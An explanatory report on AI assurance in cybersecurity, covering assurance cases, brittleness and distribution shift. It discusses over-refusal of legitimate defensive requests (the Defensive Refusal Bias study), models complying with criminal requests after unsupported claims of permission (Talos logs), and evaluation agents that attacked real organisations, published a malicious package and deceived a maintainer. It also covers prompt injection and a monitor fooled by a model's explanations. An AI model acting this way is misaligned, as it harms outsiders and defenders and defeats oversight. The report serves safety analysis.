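# AI assurance under changing and adversarial conditions, and why it matters in security work

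## What assurance means, and the argument that AI cannot provide it

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. Aviation and nuclear regulators require it before they let a system into service, because otherwise a false claim might be discovered only through an accident. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026-1 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", and the US standards institute NIST repeats this definition in its glossary. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022) uses the same definition.

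AI assurance applies this demand to systems whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The demand is hard to meet in computer security because networks change from week to week and some of the people on them are trying to get past the defences. One argument concludes that current AI systems cannot provide assurance in security work, and that nobody should trust them with consequential decisions there. It draws on safety engineering and security research, and depends on distinguishing several words that people often use interchangeably.

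A company whose security team receives thousands of alerts a day from its monitoring software might install an agent to handle them. An agent is an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that takes actions through software tools. This one reads each alert, looks up the related logs, and may disconnect a computer from the network if the signs point to an intruder. Acting quickly can stop a break-in from spreading, but disconnecting a healthy server by mistake may also take down the payroll or booking system. The company therefore wants assurance of a claim such as "this agent will not disconnect a healthy server". That claim means little unless the company also states its operating conditions, which are the range of inputs, environments and opponents the claim covers.

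Whether a disconnection counts as a fault also depends on what led to it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the same action can be legitimate or a violation, depending on whose instruction produced it and what objective it serves. If the analyst on duty orders a server offline, the agent has done its job. If the order was in a log entry written by an intruder, the disconnection is the result of prompt injection, in which an AI system reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. A record of disconnections alone would look the same in both cases. Siu and colleagues' framework checks that the agent pursues an authorised objective, that each action serves that objective, that commands come from authenticated sources, and that information stays within its privilege boundaries.

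### Reliability, robustness, capability and trust

Reliability is how often a system works. An agent that handles 999 alerts in 1,000 correctly is 99.9 per cent reliable on those alerts. Assurance concerns what anyone can justifiably expect from the agent next, given that record and everything else the company knows about it.

*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) calculates the probability that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand from two quantities. The first, *c*, is the confidence, expressed as a probability, that the system has no relevant faults. The second, *q*, is the probability that a faulty system fails on such a demand. A system without faults cannot fail, so the overall probability of failure is *q*(1 − *c*). Testing mainly provides evidence about *q*, and the reasoning behind the design provides evidence about *c*. In Rushby's account, early nuclear regulators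 in effect set *c* at zero and required tests to show that *q* was below one in a thousand. If they had accepted a *c* of 0.9, tests showing that *q* was below one in a hundred would have given the same bound on the probability of failure.

Two systems with the same failure rate on a single alert can have very different chances of getting through a long run without failure. The probability of handling *n* demands without failure is *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 1,000 alerts, this probability is 0.37 for a system supported only by testing (*c* = 0, *q* = 0.001) and 0.90 for a system with a strong case for its design (*c* = 0.9, *q* = 0.01), although both have a failure rate of one in a thousand on any single alert. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly report wide agreement that statistical testing and operating experience can demonstrate software failure rates only down to a limit, and that many standards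 look to the quality of the development process instead.

Robustness is how well a system withstands disturbance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it as accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by accuracy under ordinary ones, capped at 1. The disturbances include tools that time out, reordered data fields and reworded instructions. If an agent normally sorts 90 per cent of alerts correctly, but only 72 per cent after a software update renames the log fields, its robustness to that change is 0.8. Brittleness is an extreme lack of robustness, where performance drops suddenly in cases the system was not built or trained for.

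Capability is what a system can do at its best, and it can improve without a matching gain in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of reliability that covered consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a good deal but reliability only a little. They did not test deliberate attacks, so the finding applies to ordinary variation and accidental faults.

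One of their measures shows how capability and reliability can differ. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share *p* of repeated runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Consistency is zero for an agent that succeeds half the time, and one for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. For assurance, constant failure is easier to handle than success half the time, because the company can exclude the task in the operating conditions ("not for alerts from the mail gateway"). It has no such condition to write when the agent fails unpredictably.

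Trust is an attitude. One entry in NIST's glossary describes it as a willingness to act, expecting a good outcome, based on what others assert. JFAC, a US defence body for software and hardware assurance, separates trustworthiness, which a system has or lacks, from "trustwillingness", which is how much someone trusts it. It calls trust calibrated when the two match. An analyst who has watched the agent get two hundred alerts right will probably trust it, but assurance establishes whether that trust is justified.

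### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case is a documented argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, in a stated setting. Engineers split a top claim into smaller and smaller claims until each one rests on something they can inspect, such as a test report, a design document or a proof. For the alert-reading agent, the claim about healthy servers might split into three: the agent can tell which machines are servers, it asks a person before it disconnects one, and the network controls block the command unless a person has approved it.

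Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* that evidence can be judged sufficient only against a specific, explicit claim. An error-free test on 5,000 past alerts may be ample evidence that "the agent parses this vendor's alerts correctly", but it is almost no evidence that "no text inside an alert can make the agent disconnect a server", because the past alerts may not have contained text written to make it do so.

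A defeater is a reason to doubt some step of the case. It may be a reason to think that the claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the claim does not follow from the evidence. Rushby uses an example from Bertrand Russell, in which Alice correctly concludes that it is two o'clock by looking at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she was lucky. An assurance reviewer would fault her for not asking whether the clock was running. Similarly, if the vendor replaced the agent's language model last week, the test results are for a different system, even if the new one happens to behave just as well.

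Rushby requires a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that its authors and reviewers have searched so thoroughly for defeaters that they cannot imagine new information that would change the verdict. This standard is very hard to meet, and his later work explicitly allows for cases that fall short of it. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) proposes that a case record its residual doubts, with an estimate of their likelihood and consequences, so that whoever accepts them does so knowingly.

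### Assurance deficits

The standard term for such a remaining doubt, "assurance deficit", comes from safety engineering. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines it as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence, and describes deficits as blind spots, places in the argument for which nobody has presented evidence. Gathering the missing evidence may increase confidence or reveal a problem, so a list of deficits also shows where to look for problems. For example, if nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, a check might confirm that the program always returns a value, or it might find a loop.

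Hawkins and colleagues give four ways to reduce an assurance deficit, and all four apply to the agent. The company can change the design by adding a separate control that blocks disconnection of named servers, change the operation by letting the agent act only on laptops, add an independent line of evidence, or strengthen its existing evidence with wider tests. Hawkins and colleagues expect some deficits to remain, and ask that the effort spent on each reflect its risk.

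Their main proposal is to split the safety case into two arguments. They say that safety cases now mix direct arguments about hazards with reassurance about the quality of documents and tests, and grow so long that reviewers miss what is absent. Under their proposal, the safety argument covers only hazards and how the design controls them. A separate confidence argument goes through each inference, assumption and piece of evidence in the safety argument, and explains why the remaining deficits are tolerable. In their worked example, an insulin pump, one assumption defines "commanded" doses as those the patient requested. The matching part of the confidence argument has to address whether that definition makes clear how to classify a dose that an attacker triggers over Bluetooth.

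Rushby thinks the split is a mistake. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most steps in real safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion probable without proving it. Rushby replies that in such cases some missing premise would complete the proof, and that engineers should add it if they know anything about it. Otherwise, they cannot say how much doubt it represents, and extra claims meant to build confidence will not help them find out. For a hazard list, he adds the premise "these are the only hazards" and defends it with evidence about how the team searched.

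This disagreement matters to people who write assurance cases, but it makes less difference for the alert-reading agent than one might expect. Both methods require the company to state, as a deficit or as a premise, that it has found all the ways an alert could mislead the agent, and someone then has to produce evidence for that claim.

### Predictability in the system and in the world

How good that evidence can be depends on the system and its environment. Rushby rests assurance on two assumptions: that engineers can predict how the system will behave, and that with enough effort they can gain almost complete insight into that behaviour. He finds these credible only where both the system and its environment are predictable. Traditional aircraft systems meet this condition because engineers can model airflow over a wing very accurately, the devices are simple, and the pilots are trained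 and disciplined. Even so, the US aviation regulator insists on deterministic software. A single control law that adapted itself between take-off and high-altitude cruise would be neater, but regulators consider such laws too hard to predict, so manufacturers certify as many as 30 separate laws, with rules for switching between them.

Self-driving cars are his example of a system that lacks both kinds of predictability. They perceive the road using machine learning, which he calls opaque and unsuited to conventional assurance, and they share it with people who do unexpected things. He still expects some assurance to be possible, but with weaker claims and with much of the evidence coming from monitors that run alongside the system. He doubts that such cases can reach the standard of today's aircraft. A guarantee here means a statement that someone has proved or supported statistically, and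 that holds as long as its listed assumptions do. Guarantees may still be available for part of the system, but they don't establish whether the assumptions hold on a given day.

Security teams use three kinds of system, which differ in how predictable they are. Hand-written rules ("disconnect any laptop that contacts this address") can be inspected, and the same alert produces the same action every time. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories such as harmless and malicious, without anyone writing down the rule it applies. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small changes in such a model's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour. It adds that nobody can test all conditions. This is also true of any large conventional program, but engineers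 can reason from that program's code. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) explains that language-model agents add further difficulties because their reasoning is not deterministic and their actions change the world they observe next. For example, when the alert-reading agent disconnects a machine, it sets off new alerts, which it then reads.

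The world in which a system operates can be unpredictable in two ways. Conditions are dynamic when the world changes, for instance when the company moves its servers to a new provider or a software update alters the log format. This usually causes distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a system and those that arise in use. Conditions are adversarial when someone changes them on purpose to make the system fail. One older NIST definition of assurance addresses both, listing protection against unintentional errors alongside resistance to intentional penetration.

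The distinction also matters for the arithmetic, because the failure probability *q* refers to a randomly chosen demand, and an attacker does not choose at random. If one alert in a million would trick the agent, ordinary traffic may take years to produce it, but an attacker who has found it can send it immediately. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first and then chooses an attack to fit it. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a defence white paper, states that adversarial scenarios and operating conditions that differ from field tests both undermine assurance arguments based on testing alone.

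### The argument in five steps

With the terms in place, the case against giving current AI authority in security work runs as follows.

1. Security work meets changes that nobody listed in advance, and opponents make some of them on purpose.
2. Current AI works well only in conditions like those its developers built or tested it for.
3. So its past behaviour does not support claims about its future behaviour in security work.
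4. Authority over consequential security decisions should rest on supported claims.
5. So current AI should not hold that authority.

The premise about security work covers more than new malware. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents as both tools and targets, describes diverse attack sources and methods, and complex and variable feedback from the environment. It adds that an agent which joins the defence becomes a new attack surface. The company's alert-reading agent is therefore also something intruders can attack.

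The premise about current AI is an empirical generalisation that is broader than any one experiment. It covers both rule-based systems that cannot handle cases their designers never imagined and learned models whose accuracy falls when the data change. It holds more strongly for some systems than for others.

The claim about past behaviour follows from these premises only if we also assume that past behaviour is most of the evidence there is. That is usually not true of conventional software, since engineers can also point to reasons in the design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that finding such reasons after the fact may be infeasible for systems that use AI or machine learning, because these lack the structure and design that could supply them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* makes a stronger claim about agents. It argues that testing alone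 cannot establish the assurance that safety-critical use demands, because the space of possible failures is open-ended and nobody can enumerate it at design time. Both works leave room for other approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby mention placing the component within an architecture where it needs little or no trust, and the position paper recommends several layers of enforcement around the agent.

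No experiment could establish that authority should rest on supported claims, because this is a norm about permission. The norm has a technical counterpart in *Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025), a review of 87 papers that traces many agent security failures to permissions that stay fixed when the level of trust should change. The alert-reading agent may deserve its power to disconnect machines, then stop deserving it after reading a log that an intruder wrote. The review proposes that an agent should act only while the trust it merits exceeds the risk of the particular action. Under that rule, ranking alerts for an analyst would require much less support than disconnecting a server.

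The conclusion is therefore about who or what may decide. The company could still let the agent read alerts, summarise them or recommend a disconnection for a person to approve. The argument would apply even to an agent that made fewer mistakes than the analysts over a whole year, if nobody could give grounds for expecting the same next year.

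## Brittleness: whether rule-following systems can handle surprises and understand intent

People who think current AI works well only in familiar conditions often argue that AI systems follow rules, that no set of rules covers every case, and that these systems therefore fail when something unforeseen happens. A security agent with this weakness would be easy to defeat, because an intruder would only have to find a case the rules leave out. The argument is sound for at least one kind of system, but it is much less clear that it applies to the language models that security teams now use.

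### The case from expert systems, logic and law

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One of them, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu et al., 1979), outside experts rated treatment plans without knowing who had written them. They judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five specialists from the medical faculty.

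John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, wrote that the same program would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else for a case of cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died long before. McCarthy called such programs brittle because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. The second fault is more serious for assurance, because a program that stopped and reported an unfamiliar case could still be useful alongside a doctor.

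The frame problem is the difficulty of writing down what an action leaves unchanged. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) describes how it arose when they tried to prove in formal logic that a man could look up a telephone number and then make a call. The proof needed an extra premise, that a man who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts that might change, a programmer may need up to *mn* such premises. A security agent with 20 actions and 500 facts about the network may need up to 10,000, most of them trivial, such as "disconnecting this laptop does not change the password on that server".

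Logicians have largely solved this version of the problem. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, showed how to write one axiom for each fact, listing everything that can change the fact and specifying that it otherwise stays the same. But this works only if the programmer already knows which facts and effects matter. Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, imagines a robot that rescues its spare battery from a room by pulling out the wagon the battery sits on, which also holds a bomb. Its designers build a second robot that considers the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while that robot is still working through irrelevant ones.

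The philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart (1958) raised a similar difficulty about rules for people in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule that forbids vehicles in the park clearly covers cars, but its wording does not settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, so somebody has to decide. Lon Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. If local people want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial, it is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out. Apostol Vassilev's theorem on finite rule sets formalizes a related worry.

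A company might write a rule such as "disconnect any machine that scans the network". The rule covers a laptop that an intruder is using to scan, but also a new printer that searches for nearby computers when plugged in, which the rule's author presumably did not intend.

David Woods, who studies safety in complex systems, gives the most general account of brittleness in *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018). He contrasts it with graceful extensibility, a system's ability to extend its capacity when a surprise pushes it to its limits. Woods argues that every unit in a system has a finite capacity to adapt, and that surprises will keep testing that capacity however good the planning is. A unit close to its limit therefore needs help from its neighbours, as when an emergency department calls in staff from other wards.

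Woods's theory supports the brittleness argument less than it first appears to, because it applies to people and organisations as well as machines. Having limits therefore cannot be what disqualifies AI; the relevant test is how a system behaves near them. Suppose a software fault sends the alert-reading agent ten times the usual number of alerts, all of an unfamiliar type. In a brittle arrangement, the agent would keep disconnecting machines at the normal rate per alert, whereas in a more extensible one it would pass cases to analysts while they still had time to deal with them.

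### Three meanings of "following rules"

How far these sources apply to current AI depends on what "following rules" means. It can mean that a person wrote explicit instructions for each kind of case, as in MYCIN. It can also mean that developers trained a model to obey instructions in ordinary language. In its widest sense, it means only that everything the system does is computation.

The argument is strongest for programs that follow explicit instructions. If no rule mentions the printer, or if a rule covers it by accident, nothing else in the program can detect the mistake. Adding rules helps with the cases somebody has thought of. Hubert Dreyfus (1972) also argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that rules for applying other rules need interpreting too, so at some stage a grasp of the situation has to replace further rules.

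The argument proves too much when it is applied to computation in general. A language model produces its output by fixed arithmetical procedures, but those procedures apply to every input it can receive, so they leave no gap like the one for a bicycle in the park. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) distinguishes rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works. Human brains presumably obey the laws of physics, and people can still deal with surprises.

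It is harder to say whether models trained to obey instructions are brittle in the way hand-written rules are. When such a model reads "no vehicles in the park", it interprets "vehicle" using what it learned from a great deal of text, possibly including discussions of Hart, rather than a list its developers wrote. It will usually give some answer about roller skates, but the answer may be wrong, or may change when somebody rewords the question. These are failures of learned interpretation, and the gaps in hand-written rules do not show how often such failures occur.

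The argument therefore uses "rules" in two senses. "AI systems follow rules" is true of all of them only if following rules just means computing, but the evidence that rules fail in unforeseen cases comes from explicit instructions. A defender could argue instead that a trained model generalises from a finite set of examples in ways nobody can predict. That argument is better, and measured losses of accuracy when data change give it some support. But it is an empirical claim about particular models, so it has to be tested on them.

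### Why intent matters, and what a claim of permission is worth

In security, an unfamiliar event is often easy to describe but hard to interpret. Suppose monitoring software shows that one account has encrypted 40,000 files in ten minutes. The account may be making a backup, or it may be running ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Similarly, a network scan, in which one machine contacts many others to see which respond, may be the start of an intrusion or part of a test the company has paid for.

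Telling these cases apart depends mostly on facts outside the event itself, such as who holds the encryption key, whether the backup was scheduled, and whether a contract allows the testers to scan these machines this week. A rule can include checks of these records, and often that will be enough. But an administrator who fears that a disk is failing may start a backup early, and an intruder who has taken over the backup account may wait for the scheduled hour. The agent therefore needs access to the right evidence and the ability to draw the right conclusion when that evidence conflicts.

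Talos, the threat-research group at the networking company Cisco, published evidence in August 2026 that models often do badly at this. It studied prompt logs and project files from people using AI for criminal purposes and for finding vulnerabilities, which Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes as accidentally exposed. Talos found no sophisticated tricks; in many cases, the user claimed to own the equipment or have permission to test it, and the model complied without checking.

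In one of the Talos cases, a man wanted to send mass email to several lists of people. The model first objected that the recipients had never signed up for his service, and described the plan as close to phishing. When he said they were his own former users, the model reversed its assessment and invented an innocent explanation for list names that pointed to other companies. In another case, a model began to refuse as signs of criminal use accumulated, but only after it had supplied working tools.

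These logs do not give a failure rate, because they come from people who left traces, and nobody knows how many others gave up after a refusal. Still, in the email case, the model had identified the relevant facts and set them aside when the user offered a single unsupported statement.

An earlier experiment found almost the reverse problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges between AI models and students who were defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 21.8 per cent when students said they were authorised and 11.6 per cent when they did not say so.

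Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would produce this pattern even if the mention had no effect. Campbell and colleagues therefore reworded the refused requests to remove any mention of authorisation, and report that the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them.

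Their analysis also suggests that the models refused requests that sounded dangerous as a whole, including some legitimate defensive ones, rather than following a list of forbidden words. The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 per cent of the rest. But a classifier that used only such words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of each request's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help with making systems harder to attack, but none of the requests to analyse logs.

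The models in that experiment date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. The underlying problem remains, though. Cisco Talos reports that Hugging Face's main cloud-based language model refused to analyse forensic data during a breach of the company in July 2026. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos says he finds it hard to see how developers can support legitimate testers while keeping criminals from doing the same things.

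Intent is hard to judge partly because a criminal and an authorised tester can type the same sentence, and even a human expert could not tell them apart from the text alone. Siu and colleagues' requirement that commands come from authenticated sources matters because a signed work order gives the agent evidence that a typed claim cannot. The agent still has to judge whether the order covers what it is about to do.

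### Whether current models adapt to novelty

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation fairly directly. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built it from small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with humans, who can solve all the games.

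Reported scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose sharply between March and September 2026. The first results looked like strong support for the brittleness argument, because the best score in the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* was 0.37 per cent, and a revision in April raised it only to 0.50 per cent. By 24 July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16 per cent for the Anthropic model of that name. On 3 September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent under another.

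The two September figures differ because they came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model, records earlier moves and passes the model's choices back. The foundation uses its Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms. The Provider Adapter harness, which gave the higher figure, uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The model and the date were the same, so the gap of 37 percentage points cannot be due to progress in the model. A claim about an agent's ability to handle new situations should therefore specify the harness too. A company that changes how its alert-reading agent stores past events may change that ability considerably, even if the model stays the same.

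These results make it hard to argue that current models cannot adapt to anything their developers did not anticipate, but they don't show how well models would adapt in a company network. Developers may have trained on similar games after March. The games also have fixed rules that a player can discover by experiment, and a wrong move only adds a few actions. In a company network, an agent that disconnects a server to learn what it does has caused harm by the time it finds out. The games also have no opponent who changes the rules once the player has learned them.

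### Models that misjudged where they were

Two sets of incidents in 2026 unintentionally tested something closer to what security work requires. Both occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, where an AI agent has to break into practice systems and find a hidden piece of information. The agents reached real organisations instead. In each case, whether an action was acceptable depended on facts that the instructions had left out or misstated.

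Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the evaluation partner's machines were connected to the internet because of a set-up mistake. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope.

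The models appeared to handle this differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued. Mythos 5 briefly considered that it might be on the real internet, decided it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model stopped after recognising a real company. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped.

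Anthropic later revised much of this account, after finding a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and running experiments on the first three. In many of these experiments, researchers restarted a model partway through its run, changed what it had just read, and observed what it did next. They concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in favour of continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. They also wrote that they should not have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what it believed.

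The clearest evidence concerns Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to be a sign of real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such signs in its written reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, then, but hardly ever did so during the task. Researchers also interrupted the run to ask about real-world effects. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged possible effects. About 180 actions later, only about 15 per cent did.

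Recognising the evidence might not have stopped the model. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it took unauthorised actions in roughly 45 per cent of replays either way. It gave up its original route to publication only when a line in the output stated that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

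Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. When questioned during the attack, it said that the company was real in 89 per cent of answers and that it had authorisation in 75 per cent. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. When researchers inserted a notice that access was not permitted, the rate at which it acted against the target fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions were read-only. A direct prohibition from the operator stopped it from acting against the target altogether.

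The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. In another experiment, researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then ended the task every time, within four turns of finding that its original target had gone down. This suggests that part of the problem was giving the agent a task it could neither finish nor abandon. The Opus 4.6 version had tried to give up eight times, but the command did not work.

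The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident of its own on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, so the 19 were not independent failures.

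In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to the institute's technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), the agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of its exercise. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

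AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Willison found the result unsurprising for those reasons. Errors in some prompts also led agents to think the exercise had no legitimate solution. But AISI notes that agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had everything they needed, and it remains unsure when or to what extent they understood that the people were real.

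These agents don't seem brittle in McCarthy's sense. They met obstacles that nobody had prepared for, found ways around them, and kept working for many hours. But they misjudged which workarounds were acceptable. A more adaptable agent with the same fault might do more damage, because it would find more workarounds. Security work therefore needs separate evidence that an agent can handle surprises and that it understands what the task permits. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence only for the first.

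Newer models show signs of improvement. In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, 31 per cent of Opus 5's and 33 per cent of Mythos 5.1's. These rates are probably higher than they would be elsewhere, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

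### Rules and judgment

A developer can respond to such failures by giving a model firmer rules or by trying to improve its judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its models to think and act, says that clear rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify, and are harder to talk a model out of. However, they don't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Judgment can adapt to new cases and weigh competing considerations, but it is harder to predict and evaluate. Anthropic generally favours judgment, and reserves firm rules mainly for cases where errors would be very serious, where a model's judgment may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

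The incidents show how hard judgment can be to evaluate. Mythos 5 would have scored 79 per cent if asked whether individual pieces of evidence came from real systems, but it showed almost none of this skill in the middle of a long task. Reading the model's reasoning did not solve the problem either. Anthropic tested a monitor built on a language model on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's explanations that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the explanations, the monitor flagged about half.

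Rules are easier to check, but their reliability depends on how the company applies them. In one experiment, researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of its own activity had followed. An instruction to a trained model is therefore weaker than a rule in a conventional program. If the company tells its alert-reading agent never to disconnect a server without approval, it still has to find out whether the agent will comply after several hours of work. If the network controls instead reject the command unless a person has approved it, the company can test those controls without knowing how the agent reasons.

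A fixed control also has drawbacks. If ransomware reaches a server at three in the morning and nobody answers the phone, the approval rule gives it time to spread. The company can add an exception for ransomware, but a person or system has to decide whether the encryption is an attack or a backup, which is the judgment the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. An intruder may also try to make an attack on one server look like ransomware to get another server disconnected.

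Even Anthropic's firmest rules depend partly on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* lists a few absolute prohibitions, including one on cyber operations that are clearly meant to do harm and could cause substantial damage. These prohibitions are meant for flagrant cases, where the model knows it is doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. Less certain cases are left to broader judgment. By its own account, Mythos 5 was attacking a simulation, so it could have fully accepted such a prohibition and still published the package. A working block on internet access would have stopped it regardless of what it believed about the situation.

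## Distribution shift: what a test result is worth when conditions change

A company can test a fixed control, such as a rule that no server goes offline without approval, by trying every route a command could take. A trained agent has too many possible inputs for that, so the company tests it on a sample of alerts and draws a conclusion about the rest. The strength of that conclusion depends on how many alerts the company tests and whether later alerts resemble them.

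### What testing supports when nothing changes

Suppose the agent fails on a share *p* of alerts, and the company tests it on *n* alerts. If the tests are independent, the probability that the agent passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company can find the failure rate at which the agent would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

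By the statistical rule of three, a company that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent. To support a rate of one in a million, the company would need about three million clean tests.

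The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 alerts came from only 30 incidents, and the agent tends to get all the alerts in an incident right or all of them wrong, the company has closer to 30 tests, and the limit is about 10 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the test alerts come from the conditions in which the agent will work, which is no longer true under distribution shift.

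### How conditions change

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers between training and use. The same definition works for a change between testing and use. For the alert-reading agent, the input is an alert with its logs, and the correct answer is whether to disconnect the machine.

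Sometimes only the inputs shift. If the company moves its servers to a new provider, the agent may receive many more alerts about cloud storage, but the right response to each alert stays the same. Its error rate will rise if it was always poor at cloud alerts and the tests contained few of them.

The frequency of each class can also shift. Suppose the agent catches 90 per cent of intrusions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless alerts. When 100 alerts in every 1,000 are genuine, it flags 90 intrusions and 45 harmless alerts. When only 10 are genuine, it flags nine intrusions and about 50 harmless alerts. The agent judges each kind of alert as accurately as before, but the share of its disconnections that are justified drops from two-thirds to about 15 per cent.

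Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in the correct answer for the same input. For example, a remote-control program on a laptop may have been a sure sign of an intruder until the IT department began using it for support. The alert looks the same as before, but disconnecting the laptop is now a mistake.

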